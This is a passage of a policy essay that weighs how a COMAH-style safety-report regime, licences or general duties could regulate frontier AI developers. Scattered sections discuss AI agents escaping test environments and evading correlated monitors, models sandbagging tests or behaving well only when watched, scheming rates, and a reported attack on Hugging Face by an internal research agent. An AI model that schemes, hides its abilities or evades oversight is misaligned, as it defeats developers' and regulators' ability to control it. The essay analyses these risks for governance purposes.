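Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar argument for regulating AI companies rather than models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Separate reports might find that neither is very dangerous, but they would not cover what could happen if the agent consulted the weaker model. Some risks, such as a spy stealing a training method, do not depend on a particular model.

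It is also difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers are working on continual learning, which would keep adjusting a model's weights. A training run has a clearer start and finish, but the resulting model can change afterwards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a company can turn one assessed system into several variants that then develop separately.

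If the company is the regulated unit, its models are like the tanks and reactors on a chemical site. The company must demonstrate safety, and its report has a general part on how the company works and a part on each dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish a safety framework, which applies to all of a developer's frontier systems, from a safety case, which applies to one.

COMAH regulates chemical sites, which have physical boundaries, but an AI company may train a model in rented data centres in several countries. An AI version of the law would have to cover the whole corporate group and any computers it uses.

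### Where a developer would have to wait

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval gates before training, release of a model's weights, and access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. A COMAH-type regime could put hold points at the same stages and add one before internal deployment. At each hold point, the developer would wait for the regulator's conclusions before proceeding, but those conclusions would not have to be favourable.

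Like building a chemical plant, a large training run is expensive and planned in advance, and changes to the design are cheapest before it starts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that developers could alter their training methods to limit a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If an examiner asks before training why the data includes papers on making viruses more infectious, the developer can simply remove them, whereas after training it may have to train the model again.

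Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the report at that stage could describe the training method, the expected capabilities, the security of the computers and the test results that would make the developer stop. COMAH makes a similar allowance in the pre-construction report for details the operator has not settled.

A hold point before internal deployment would cover harm that happens before release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon was involved in the break-in, so a hold point before release would not have applied to that research model.

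Kwon and Casper write that a model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, so no moment clearly counts as the start of internal deployment. The regulator could avoid this problem by tying the hold point to what the model has access to. A developer would have to wait before first letting a model with dangerous capabilities use the internet, change the company's code or start training runs. Access records would show when it had done so, and the rule would apply whether the developer called the work a test, research or normal business.

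A developer has to run its model to find out what it can do, and the regulator needs the results to examine the safety report. The owner of a chemical plant can test its tanks with water while it waits for that examination. An AI developer has no such harmless substitute, because testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. The best solution may be for the regulator to check before training that the test computers are isolated, and then let the developer run tests on them while it waits.

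Release is the easiest event to identify, but the type of release matters because nobody can recall published weights. Under COMAH's rule, a company could publish the weights the day after receiving a very critical letter from the regulator. A lawmaker could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to decide, before the waiting period ends, whether the developer's measures are seriously deficient. Even then, a developer could permanently release a model about which the regulator had lesser doubts.

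### What the report would have to demonstrate

The five purposes of a COMAH safety report in regulation 8 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* could become the following.

| COMAH safety report | AI version |
| --- | --- |
| The prevention policy and management system are in effect | The developer follows its safety framework, and named people can stop a test or a release |
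| The operator has identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures | The developer has worked out how its models could cause a catastrophe and has taken the necessary measures |
| The plant is adequately safe and reliable | The training, safeguards, isolation and monitoring are adequately reliable |
| An internal emergency plan exists and supports an external one | The developer can shut a model down and warn victims, and officials can deal with the effects outside the company |
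| The authority has enough information for decisions about nearby development | Organisations that connect the model to important systems, and their regulators, have enough information to decide whether to do so |

A published framework doesn't show that the company follows it, so for the first demonstration an examiner would want evidence that it affects decisions, such as the record of a release that managers postponed after a bad test result.

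Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer sets limits for dangerous capabilities and shows that the model stays below them. The developer also has to justify the limits, because a model that stays below them could still do great harm if they are set too high.

Under the sketch, the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's benchmark of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes one in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, so the AI target is 100 times stricter.

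No developer could show by testing that it had met this target. If a system runs for N years without an accident, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly accident rate is below about 3/N. To get down to one in ten million, the developer would need:

3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million accident-free years

Neither a chemical operator nor an AI developer can wait for enough major accidents to measure how often they happen. The chemical operator can instead estimate the probability by combining failure rates for parts such as hoses and valves, which engineers have used at many sites for decades. Nobody has a comparable record of how often a new model deceives the software that monitors it. The probability in an AI safety report would therefore be mostly a guess, and the examiner would learn more from the report's account of the events that could lead to an accident.

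Suppose, with invented figures, that a test environment fails to contain an agent in one test in 50, and that the monitor misses one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one test in 1,000. But the developer may use another copy of the same model as the monitor. If every flaw that helps the agent escape also makes the monitor miss the escape, an agent escapes unnoticed in one test in 50. This is the same kind of joint failure as the shared power supply at the fuel depot.

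The third demonstration would correct a weakness in many existing AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that in these cases developers usually argue, at the time of deployment, that tests have found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they survive testing. The COMAH requirement already covers design, construction, operation and maintenance. A developer under an equivalent requirement would have to justify its choice of training data and methods as well as its test results.

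The report would also have to explain how the company uses its own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) recommends disclosing information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage is particularly hard for outsiders to guess. An examiner might find, for instance, that 5,000 agents run overnight with permission to change the company's security software.

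COMAH operators must test their internal emergency plans at least every three years. An AI developer would need to test its plan far more often, because it would replace its models several times in that period. A useful drill would measure how quickly engineers can stop every copy of an agent and change every password it could have learned. The local authority writes the external emergency plan for a chemical site, but a national cyber-security agency would be a more sensible choice for AI.

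The siting information transfers least well, because planners can draw a circle around a depot but a model's users may be anywhere. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case for a general-purpose model has to cover the wider system and the setting in which people use it. For example, a hospital that wants a model to suggest drug doses needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. The developer can supply some of this information, but the hospital has to show that its doctors would catch the errors.

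### Evidence where good practice is missing

COMAH operators can base much of their argument on recognised codes. AI developers could do the same for some subjects, because there are established standards for separating computer networks, controlling passwords and vetting staff. They have much less to rely on when they argue about how a model will behave.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Researchers do not know how far test results apply in other situations, or whether a future model might deliberately do badly in a test to hide its abilities.

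A COMAH operator in this position may have to argue from first principles. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several kinds of evidence that could support such an argument, including experiments, mathematical and conceptual reasons for expecting a method to work, evidence about how the company is organised, and failed attempts by a "red team" to break the safeguards.

AISI notes that a red team's failure is persuasive only if the team is capable and has a good reason to succeed. A developer could check this by secretly giving the team a weakened safeguard. If the team breaks the weakened version in two days but cannot break the real one in a month, its failure is good evidence that the real safeguard works. If it cannot break either, it may lack the skill.

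When the evidence is still poor, the developer can reduce the hazard, as HSE expects chemical operators to do first. Showing that a model has no access to the company's payment system is easier than showing that it would never misuse that access, which nobody knows how to do. Removing the access would make the model somewhat less useful.

### What "seriously deficient" could mean

A tank of chlorine is not seriously deficient just because chlorine is poisonous. Similarly, a regulator would have to judge a model's safeguards against its capabilities. These would be plausible cases of serious deficiency:

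- A model can break into well-defended networks, and the developer runs it on computers with an open route to the internet.
- A model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and strangers routinely get past its refusals.
- Hundreds of employees can copy the weights of either model without anyone noticing.

A failure to carry out earlier instructions would count against the developer too, as it does under COMAH.

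COMAH's power to close only part of a site would transfer well to AI. The regulator could prohibit a developer from giving its agents internet access while customers continued to use the same model to draft letters.

The test would work badly when the evidence is missing. An inspector who doubts the depot's report can try the valve, but an examiner who doubts that a model behaves well when unobserved may have no way to settle the matter. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Under COMAH's duty to prohibit, by contrast, an unconvincing argument is not enough to close a site.

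Copying COMAH's wording could therefore leave the regulator unable to stop a model that might be extremely dangerous. One solution would be to treat a lack of credible evidence for an essential safeguard as a serious deficiency, but only for models above a high capability threshold. For those models, the regime would then be close to requiring the regulator's acceptance.

### Published weights and developers abroad

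The regulator's only good opportunity to stop a model with openly published weights is before publication. After that, a stop order can forbid the developer to distribute or update the weights, but it does not affect the copies that other people have made. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 100 people still have copies as capable as the original and can make more.

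A stop order would also have limited force abroad. COMAH sites are all in Great Britain, where inspectors can enter them and courts can enforce orders. A British AI regulator could order an American company to stop serving British customers, but it could not enter the company's data centre in Texas or halt a training run there. An AI agent that escaped from that data centre could still attack a British hospital.

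COMAH never solved the problem of risks from abroad for chemicals. The 2015 regulations, as first made, required the authority to send information to another EU country if an accident at a British site could affect it, but gave the authority no power over plants in other countries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could put pressure on foreign developers by making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. This would help the countries that control the supply of chips, for as long as developers need those chips. A British government acting alone would have less influence, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

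Even a broad agreement between countries would be hard to verify. A Hoover Institution paper argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. The regime would work best in the country where developers are based, which for many is the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies there.

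### Four releases in 105 days

Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between 9 June and 22 September 2026. Those 105 days are shorter than HSE's four-month target for a revised COMAH report. If Anthropic had sent a report on 9 June and waited four months for the conclusions before releasing Fable 5, the model would have come out around 9 October, after the actual release date of Opus 5.5.

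The company released a new model every 35 days on average. If each model's report took four months to examine, the regulator would be examining three or four of the company's reports at any time. Sending each report earlier would help only if the company had stopped changing the model by then.

The table compares three remedies against a full examination of every model. It is based on the illustrative assumptions that examining a short supplement takes three weeks and that only one of the four models crosses a capability threshold.

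| Arrangement | How long the four models wait |
| --- | --- |
| Full examination of every model | Four months each |
| Standing company report with short supplements | Three weeks each |
| Hold point only at a capability threshold | Four months for one model, no wait for the others |
| Resident inspectors without a hold point | No wait |

Under a system of supplements, the regulator would examine a full report when the company entered the regime. The developer would then describe only what was different about each new model, much as COMAH operators can leave out information they have already sent. Four three-week examinations take 84 days, so one team could have examined Anthropic's models in turn, including the last two, which came out exactly three weeks apart.

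This depends on someone correctly judging what has changed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March it may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows a margin for improvement, which includes further training using up to roughly 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once the model exceeds the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. The regulator should measure the margin from the last model it examined in full, because three updates that each add 4% would add 12% in total without any of them exceeding the margin alone.

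A hold point at a capability threshold would give the regulator time to fully examine the models that most need it. The regulator could apply its conclusions to later models with similar capabilities and the same safeguards, so that it doesn't have to stop every successor. The weakness is the test, because a developer facing a four-month delay has a strong reason to interpret a borderline result as a pass. Independent testers should therefore run the final test.

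Resident inspectors would not have to wait for a release or rely on the developer's description of its changes. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. There is a small precedent in AI. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over six days (METR, 2026). But they were investigating a past attack, and OpenAI could redact parts of their report. Resident inspectors would need a legal right to enter the premises, see the records and report their findings.

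An inspector might also have to act quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. An inspector might have disagreed, or she might have deferred to people who knew the system better. To stop the evaluation herself, she would need a power like the one HSE inspectors have under section 22 of the 1974 Act to halt a single dangerous activity.

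The three remedies would work better together than separately. Supplements would keep the regulator's information current, and only models that crossed a threshold would wait for a full examination. Inspectors could look for changes the developer had left out of its supplements. If a government could afford only one remedy, the threshold would be the best choice for models whose weights the developer planned to publish, since an inspector's order after publication would come too late. For models that a company keeps on its own computers, resident inspectors would probably be more useful, because they could see how staff use the models day to day.

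## Arguments for a licence, a safety report or a general duty for AI developers

Thresholds, supplements and resident inspectors would help a regulator notice a dangerous model in time, but a developer may want to release the model anyway. If the developer needed a licence, the regulator could refuse to grant one. Under a COMAH-type regime, the developer would have to wait for the regulator's conclusions but could then ignore them unless its measures were seriously deficient. Under a general duty, it could release the model immediately and answer for the results later.

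Nobody seems to have proposed COMAH itself as a model for AI. The closest suggestion is a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which its author calls a thought experiment. The post draws on REACH, the EU law that makes companies register the potentially hazardous chemicals they make or import in large amounts. Most writers on AI have argued for licences, for safety cases in general, or against any control before release.

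### The case for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a supervisory authority punishes a breach after it has happened, whereas a licence can prevent it. The paper gives three reasons why this matters for frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to control how people use a model after release, and capabilities spread quickly.

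One of their examples is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. LLaMA was not dangerous enough for this to cause a catastrophe, but if it had been able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, no fine could have removed the copies.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for both deploying and developing models. A deployment licence would resemble the approval a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. A development licence would cover models that could be stolen, or used by staff, before release. The paper gives two American precedents for regulating this earlier stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register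 with the government and accept inspections.

They would require a licence only for the highest-risk activities, and only if there were evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. The evidence of possible large-scale harm is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers, though that attack was far from a catastrophe.

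*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider requiring approval for frontier models, but lists four measures for them to pursue first. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the American drug regulator, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in several ways, partly because the product is hard to define and its possible harms are very uncertain.

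The best objection to licensing is that a regulator needs a standard for judging applications. A drug company can give half the patients in a trial a placebo and count how many recover in each group. No comparable trial shows that a model will behave well when nobody is watching, so officials might refuse every application or approve them on a hunch. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that rules made too early could become hard to change and could burden safety research.

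This reply is weaker for hazards that examiners already know how to test for. For example, a regulator could hire a team to try to steal a model's weights, and refuse a licence until the developer had fixed any weaknesses the team exploited.

### The case for a duty enforced afterwards

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had given feedback on the ideas in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, replied to it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He thought the law should regulate how people use a general-purpose model, because its developer, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that every use will be safe.

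Licensing could favour incumbents. In an invented example, a licence application costs £10 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning £5 billion a year but two thirds of the money of a start-up that has raised £15 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A high threshold for requiring a licence would help more, because it would exempt most start-ups.

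A general duty also requires less foresight from officials. An examiner has to predict what a model will do, whereas a court can read the logs after an accident to see what it did. But under a general duty like those in the 1974 Act, an inspector could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet before it caused any harm.

The obvious weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that one catastrophe costing £50 billion happens for every 100 near misses. If developers paid £500 million in extra damages for each near miss, they would pay for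 the whole risk while they were still able to.

This would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but a court would need to know whether the ratio was one in 100 or one in 10,000. It would therefore be about as uncertain as an examiner, though it would have one real incident to learn from. Weil's remedy also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

### The case for a safety report

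Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules, such as a rule that every developer must run a certain test. They identify six conditions that favour safety cases:

- experts don't know which precise actions would reduce the risk enough;
- rules are slow to change once somebody has made them;
- developers know much more than regulators;
- the activity is very risky;
- the requirement covers only a few developers;
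- those developers can afford the cost.

They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They are less sure that the risk is high, because experts disagree, or that the number of developers will stay small.

Safety cases also have disadvantages compared with specific rules. Outsiders can check whether a developer follows a clear rule more easily than they can check a long technical argument that the developer may keep partly secret. Inspectors can enforce a rule more consistently, and a developer can tell in advance whether it complies. Buhl and colleagues would therefore add specific rules for better-understood risks. As frontier models become more capable, the regulator could also use the best safety cases to write rules for later models that are only as capable as the ones those cases covered.

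The six conditions support asking for a safety case instead of imposing a checklist. They do not show whether the regulator should have to agree with it. Someone who accepts all six could still prefer a nuclear-style licence to COMAH, because a licensing regulator can also ask for a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues' advice on timing gives more support to a regime like COMAH. They suggest that regulators could start by collecting safety cases without the power to restrict deployment, and add powers if there is evidence that future models pose serious risks. The bodies that review the cases could give advice or feedback at first and make decisions later. A duty to send the developer written conclusions would be a step between collecting safety cases and making decisions about them, and would give examiners practice in assessing them.

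A government that adopts a report regime as a first step may never add the later powers. COMAH has since 1999 required the regulator to give its conclusions on each safety report, but it still does not make the regulator's acceptance a requirement. A government could reduce this risk by writing the next step into the same law, for example by making the regulator's agreement compulsory from a fixed date for models above a stated capability.

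*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar progression. The law would begin with a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems are safe and secure", and regulators would watch closely how developers met it. The paper suggests that regulators might ask for a safety case before deployment, and that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice emerged, the law would become more specific. For example, a duty to protect model weights might become a rule that two named people must authorise every copy.

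American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules and later adding a more principle-based approach. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might also be better for AI if any of their seven assumptions turned out to be wrong. Two of these are that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. These two assumptions explain why Schuett and colleagues want developers to choose the methods but do not trust them to work unsupervised.

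Their broad principle is close to a general duty, to which they add the safety case and close supervision. COMAH relates to the 1974 Act in roughly the same way.

The main objection to the report model is that, unlike a licence, it would not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights after receiving a critical letter from the regulator. A chemical company that ignored such a letter would still be operating a site that inspectors could visit.

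### Whether examiners can judge the evidence

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators find it much easier to assess a developer's safety practices than to specify them. This is plausible, since people can often judge work they could not do themselves. But an examiner also has to notice what a safety case leaves out, and that requires nearly as much expertise as its writers have.

The number of examiners matters too. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The EU's AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety shortly before it gained its enforcement powers. The following estimate of the staff a regulator would need uses a figure of ten models a year, which is about the rate at which Anthropic released models in the summer of 2026. The other figures in the estimate are invented.

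| | Examine every model | Examine one model in four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 6 | 6 |
| Models examined a year | 60 | 15 |
| Specialists per examination | 10 for four months | 10 for four months |
| Full-time specialists needed | 200 | 50 |

AISI could not examine every model, even if its staff gave up all their other work. It could probably examine the quarter of models that crossed a capability threshold, but this would take up to half of its technical staff. The AI Office would fall slightly short of being able to examine even that quarter.

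Funding should not be an obstacle. If each specialist cost £250,000 a year, including overheads, 50 would cost £12.5 million a year. The regulator could recover this from the six developers, at about £2 million each, as HSE and its partners recover their costs from chemical sites.

Hiring qualified examiners would be harder, because developers want to employ the same people. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to pay more than usual public-sector salaries. They also want examiners to have access to the model itself, so they can repeat some of the developer's tests. Without that access, even an excellent examiner could judge only how well the developer had written its report.

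Weak examiners do the most damage under a licence, because they can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Under a safety report regime, their mistakes would cause some delay and leave developers with an unhelpful letter, but they could still miss a serious deficiency. A general duty depends least on examiners and most on courts, which would have better evidence but would often get it too late to prevent harm.

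### Models that may work against the examiner

Safety engineers usually deal with accidental failures, such as a burst hose at a fuel depot, which do not depend on whether an inspector is present. But people try to get past a model's safeguards, and a future model might behave well only while it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues warn that this could make observations of a model's behaviour unreliable as evidence.

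Repeated attempts show why this matters. Suppose a safeguard fails in 1% of tests. If the failures are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A real attacker may do better, because they can learn from each failed attempt what to try next. A safeguard with a failure rate that would be acceptable for a valve could therefore be useless against a determined attacker.

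Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to learn more from safety engineering, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. That work reduced a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk, meaning risk that is left after precautions. But if a company ran 5,000 agents a night and 1% of them schemed, it would have 50 cases every night. Whether it could reasonably accept that would depend on what the agents could do.

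Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security have historically been separate fields and that engineers have found it hard to adapt safety cases to security. This is a good reason not to copy a chemical safety report line by line, but developers can still make a structured argument in which they treat the model as a possible opponent.

Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause serious harm, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it would reliably refrain, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause such harm. The control argument is best suited to a model that might work against its developer. A bank does not have to prove that every cashier is honest if no cashier can open the vault alone. Similarly, a developer could show that its agents have no way to send data outside the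 company, even if they tried. This is harder to show for a model that can find flaws in the network that confines it.

A licence would not solve this problem, because the examiner would depend on the same evidence. But a licensing regulator can refuse a licence if the evidence is poor, whereas a COMAH-type regulator has to show that something is wrong. This difference matters most for a model that might be hiding its faults.

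### Capture and false assurance

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it supervises instead of the public. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case leaves more room for capture than a clear rule, because the examiner has to use judgement. She may also come to rely on the developer to understand the technology. On the other hand, lobbyists may find it easier to influence one set of rules than the review of every safety case.

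Anderljung and colleagues suggest several protections, including a waiting period before officials may work for the companies they supervised, and regular rotation of roles within the regulator. Both have drawbacks in a field with few experts. A two-year ban on examiners joining an AI company would discourage some of the best candidates, and an examiner who changes post takes her knowledge of the developer with her.

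A developer would probably put more pressure on officials over a licence than over the regulator's conclusions on a safety report, because it could proceed without favourable conclusions but not without a licence. Ministers who want their own country's companies to stay ahead could add to the pressure. Officials can still quietly soften their conclusions, however. Publishing each letter that sets out the conclusions, apart from security details and trade secrets, would let outside researchers ask why the regulator had ignored an obvious flaw.

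False assurance can happen even if everybody is honest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they can distort what people believe, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a case a developer writes afterwards to justify a release could become "paper safety", as safety reports sometimes have in older industries.

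Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also ask an outside group for a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history does not seem decisive, because an examiner who has read only the developer's case would still learn something from a good argument against it.

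There is little hard evidence on how well any of these approaches works. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few studies have tested this belief.

### How likely a catastrophe must be to justify refusal

Suppose an examiner has finished reading a safety report and is still unconvinced that a model's safeguards would stop terrorists from using it. All the figures in this example are invented. Refusing to allow the release would cost the developer and its customers D = £200 million. A catastrophe would cost L = £50 billion, including a money value for the deaths. If p is the probability that the release would lead to the catastrophe, refusal pays when the expected loss is greater than the cost of refusing:

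p × L > D

p > D/L = £200 million ÷ £50 billion = 0.4%

An examiner who was 99% sure the release would be harmless should therefore still refuse, because the remaining 1% is more than 0.4%. The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Refusal pays above |
| --- | --- |
| £500 million | 40% |
| £5 billion | 4% |
| £50 billion | 0.4% |
| £5 trillion | 0.004% |

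A general duty enforced by the courts would usually be enough for the smallest of these losses, but refusing a licence could be right for the largest, even if the chance of disaster were one in 20,000.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP works even for a model that might end human civilisation, where the loss looks infinite, because a developer may stop adding safeguards when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the loss is infinite, so is the benefit of any measure that makes it less likely, and no finite cost is disproportionate. The regulator would have to put a finite value on the loss or set a maximum tolerable probability.

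The developer's calculation may also differ from society's. A company worth £10 billion can lose at most £10 billion in a catastrophe. If it would have to bear the whole £200 million cost of refusal, it would gain on average from releasing the model unless the probability of catastrophe were above 2%. At probabilities between 0.4% and 2%, the release would be good for the company and bad for everyone else. The richest developers could pay for a £50 billion accident, but not for one that cost £5 trillion.

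This depends on p, which nobody can yet estimate well. The examiner would need to know how many terrorists will try to use the model, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how much its advice will help them. None of these has the kind of long record that exists for hoses and valves, and each new model may change the answers. If one expert put p at 0.1% and another at 2%, the first should allow the release and the second should refuse it, and no quick experiment would show who was right.

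In that situation, the law's default determines whether the developer can release the model. A licence requirement would prevent release, whereas COMAH's rule would allow it.

Sometimes it is better to delay the decision and collect more evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safeguards have a hidden flaw, and a flawed model would lead to the catastrophe 40% of the time. The overall probability is then 0.4%, so releasing the model and refusing it both have an expected cost of £200 million. A further test would delay the release by a month, at a cost of £20 million, and would find the flaw half the time. If the regulator refused the model only when the test found the flaw, the expected cost would be:

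£20 million + (0.5% × £200 million) + (0.5% × 40% × £50 billion) = £121 million

Running even this mediocre test is much better than making either choice immediately. COMAH's hold point gives examiners some time to ask for a test like this, but they must send their conclusions within a reasonable period. An AI law could let the regulator extend the wait for a specific test, up to a fixed limit. Developers would probably accept this more readily than an open-ended refusal.

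### Whether competitors would wait

The break-even calculation assumes that refusing one model prevents the catastrophe. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, refusal might prevent only half of the expected harm, which would double the break-even probability to 0.8%. If the rival released its model the next day, refusal would prevent almost none of the harm.

A voluntary wait is difficult for the same reason. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and a month's lead is worth £300 million. A developer that waits a month alone gives its rival that lead, but if both wait, neither gains on the other. Each might therefore support a law that bound both, but refuse to wait without one.

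*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues on similar grounds that competing companies should not decide for themselves when to abandon a safeguard. It gives the example of Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying safety document (the model card) despite promising to report publicly on its models.

Under a COMAH-type regime, both developers would have to wait for the regulator's conclusions. But if both then received critical letters, the race would resume, and the one that took its letter more seriously would lose. A chemical company risks less by taking a month to fix a fault, because its rivals can't win the whole chlorine market in that time. A licence would hold back both developers until they had satisfied the regulator.

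Neither regime would bind a developer in a country with weaker rules. If a government expects such a rival to catch up in a month, it should count only one month of added safety as the benefit of refusing permission. It would still have a good reason to refuse if the developer could use the month to repair the safeguard, or if hospitals and power companies could use it to fix the flaws the model had learned to exploit.
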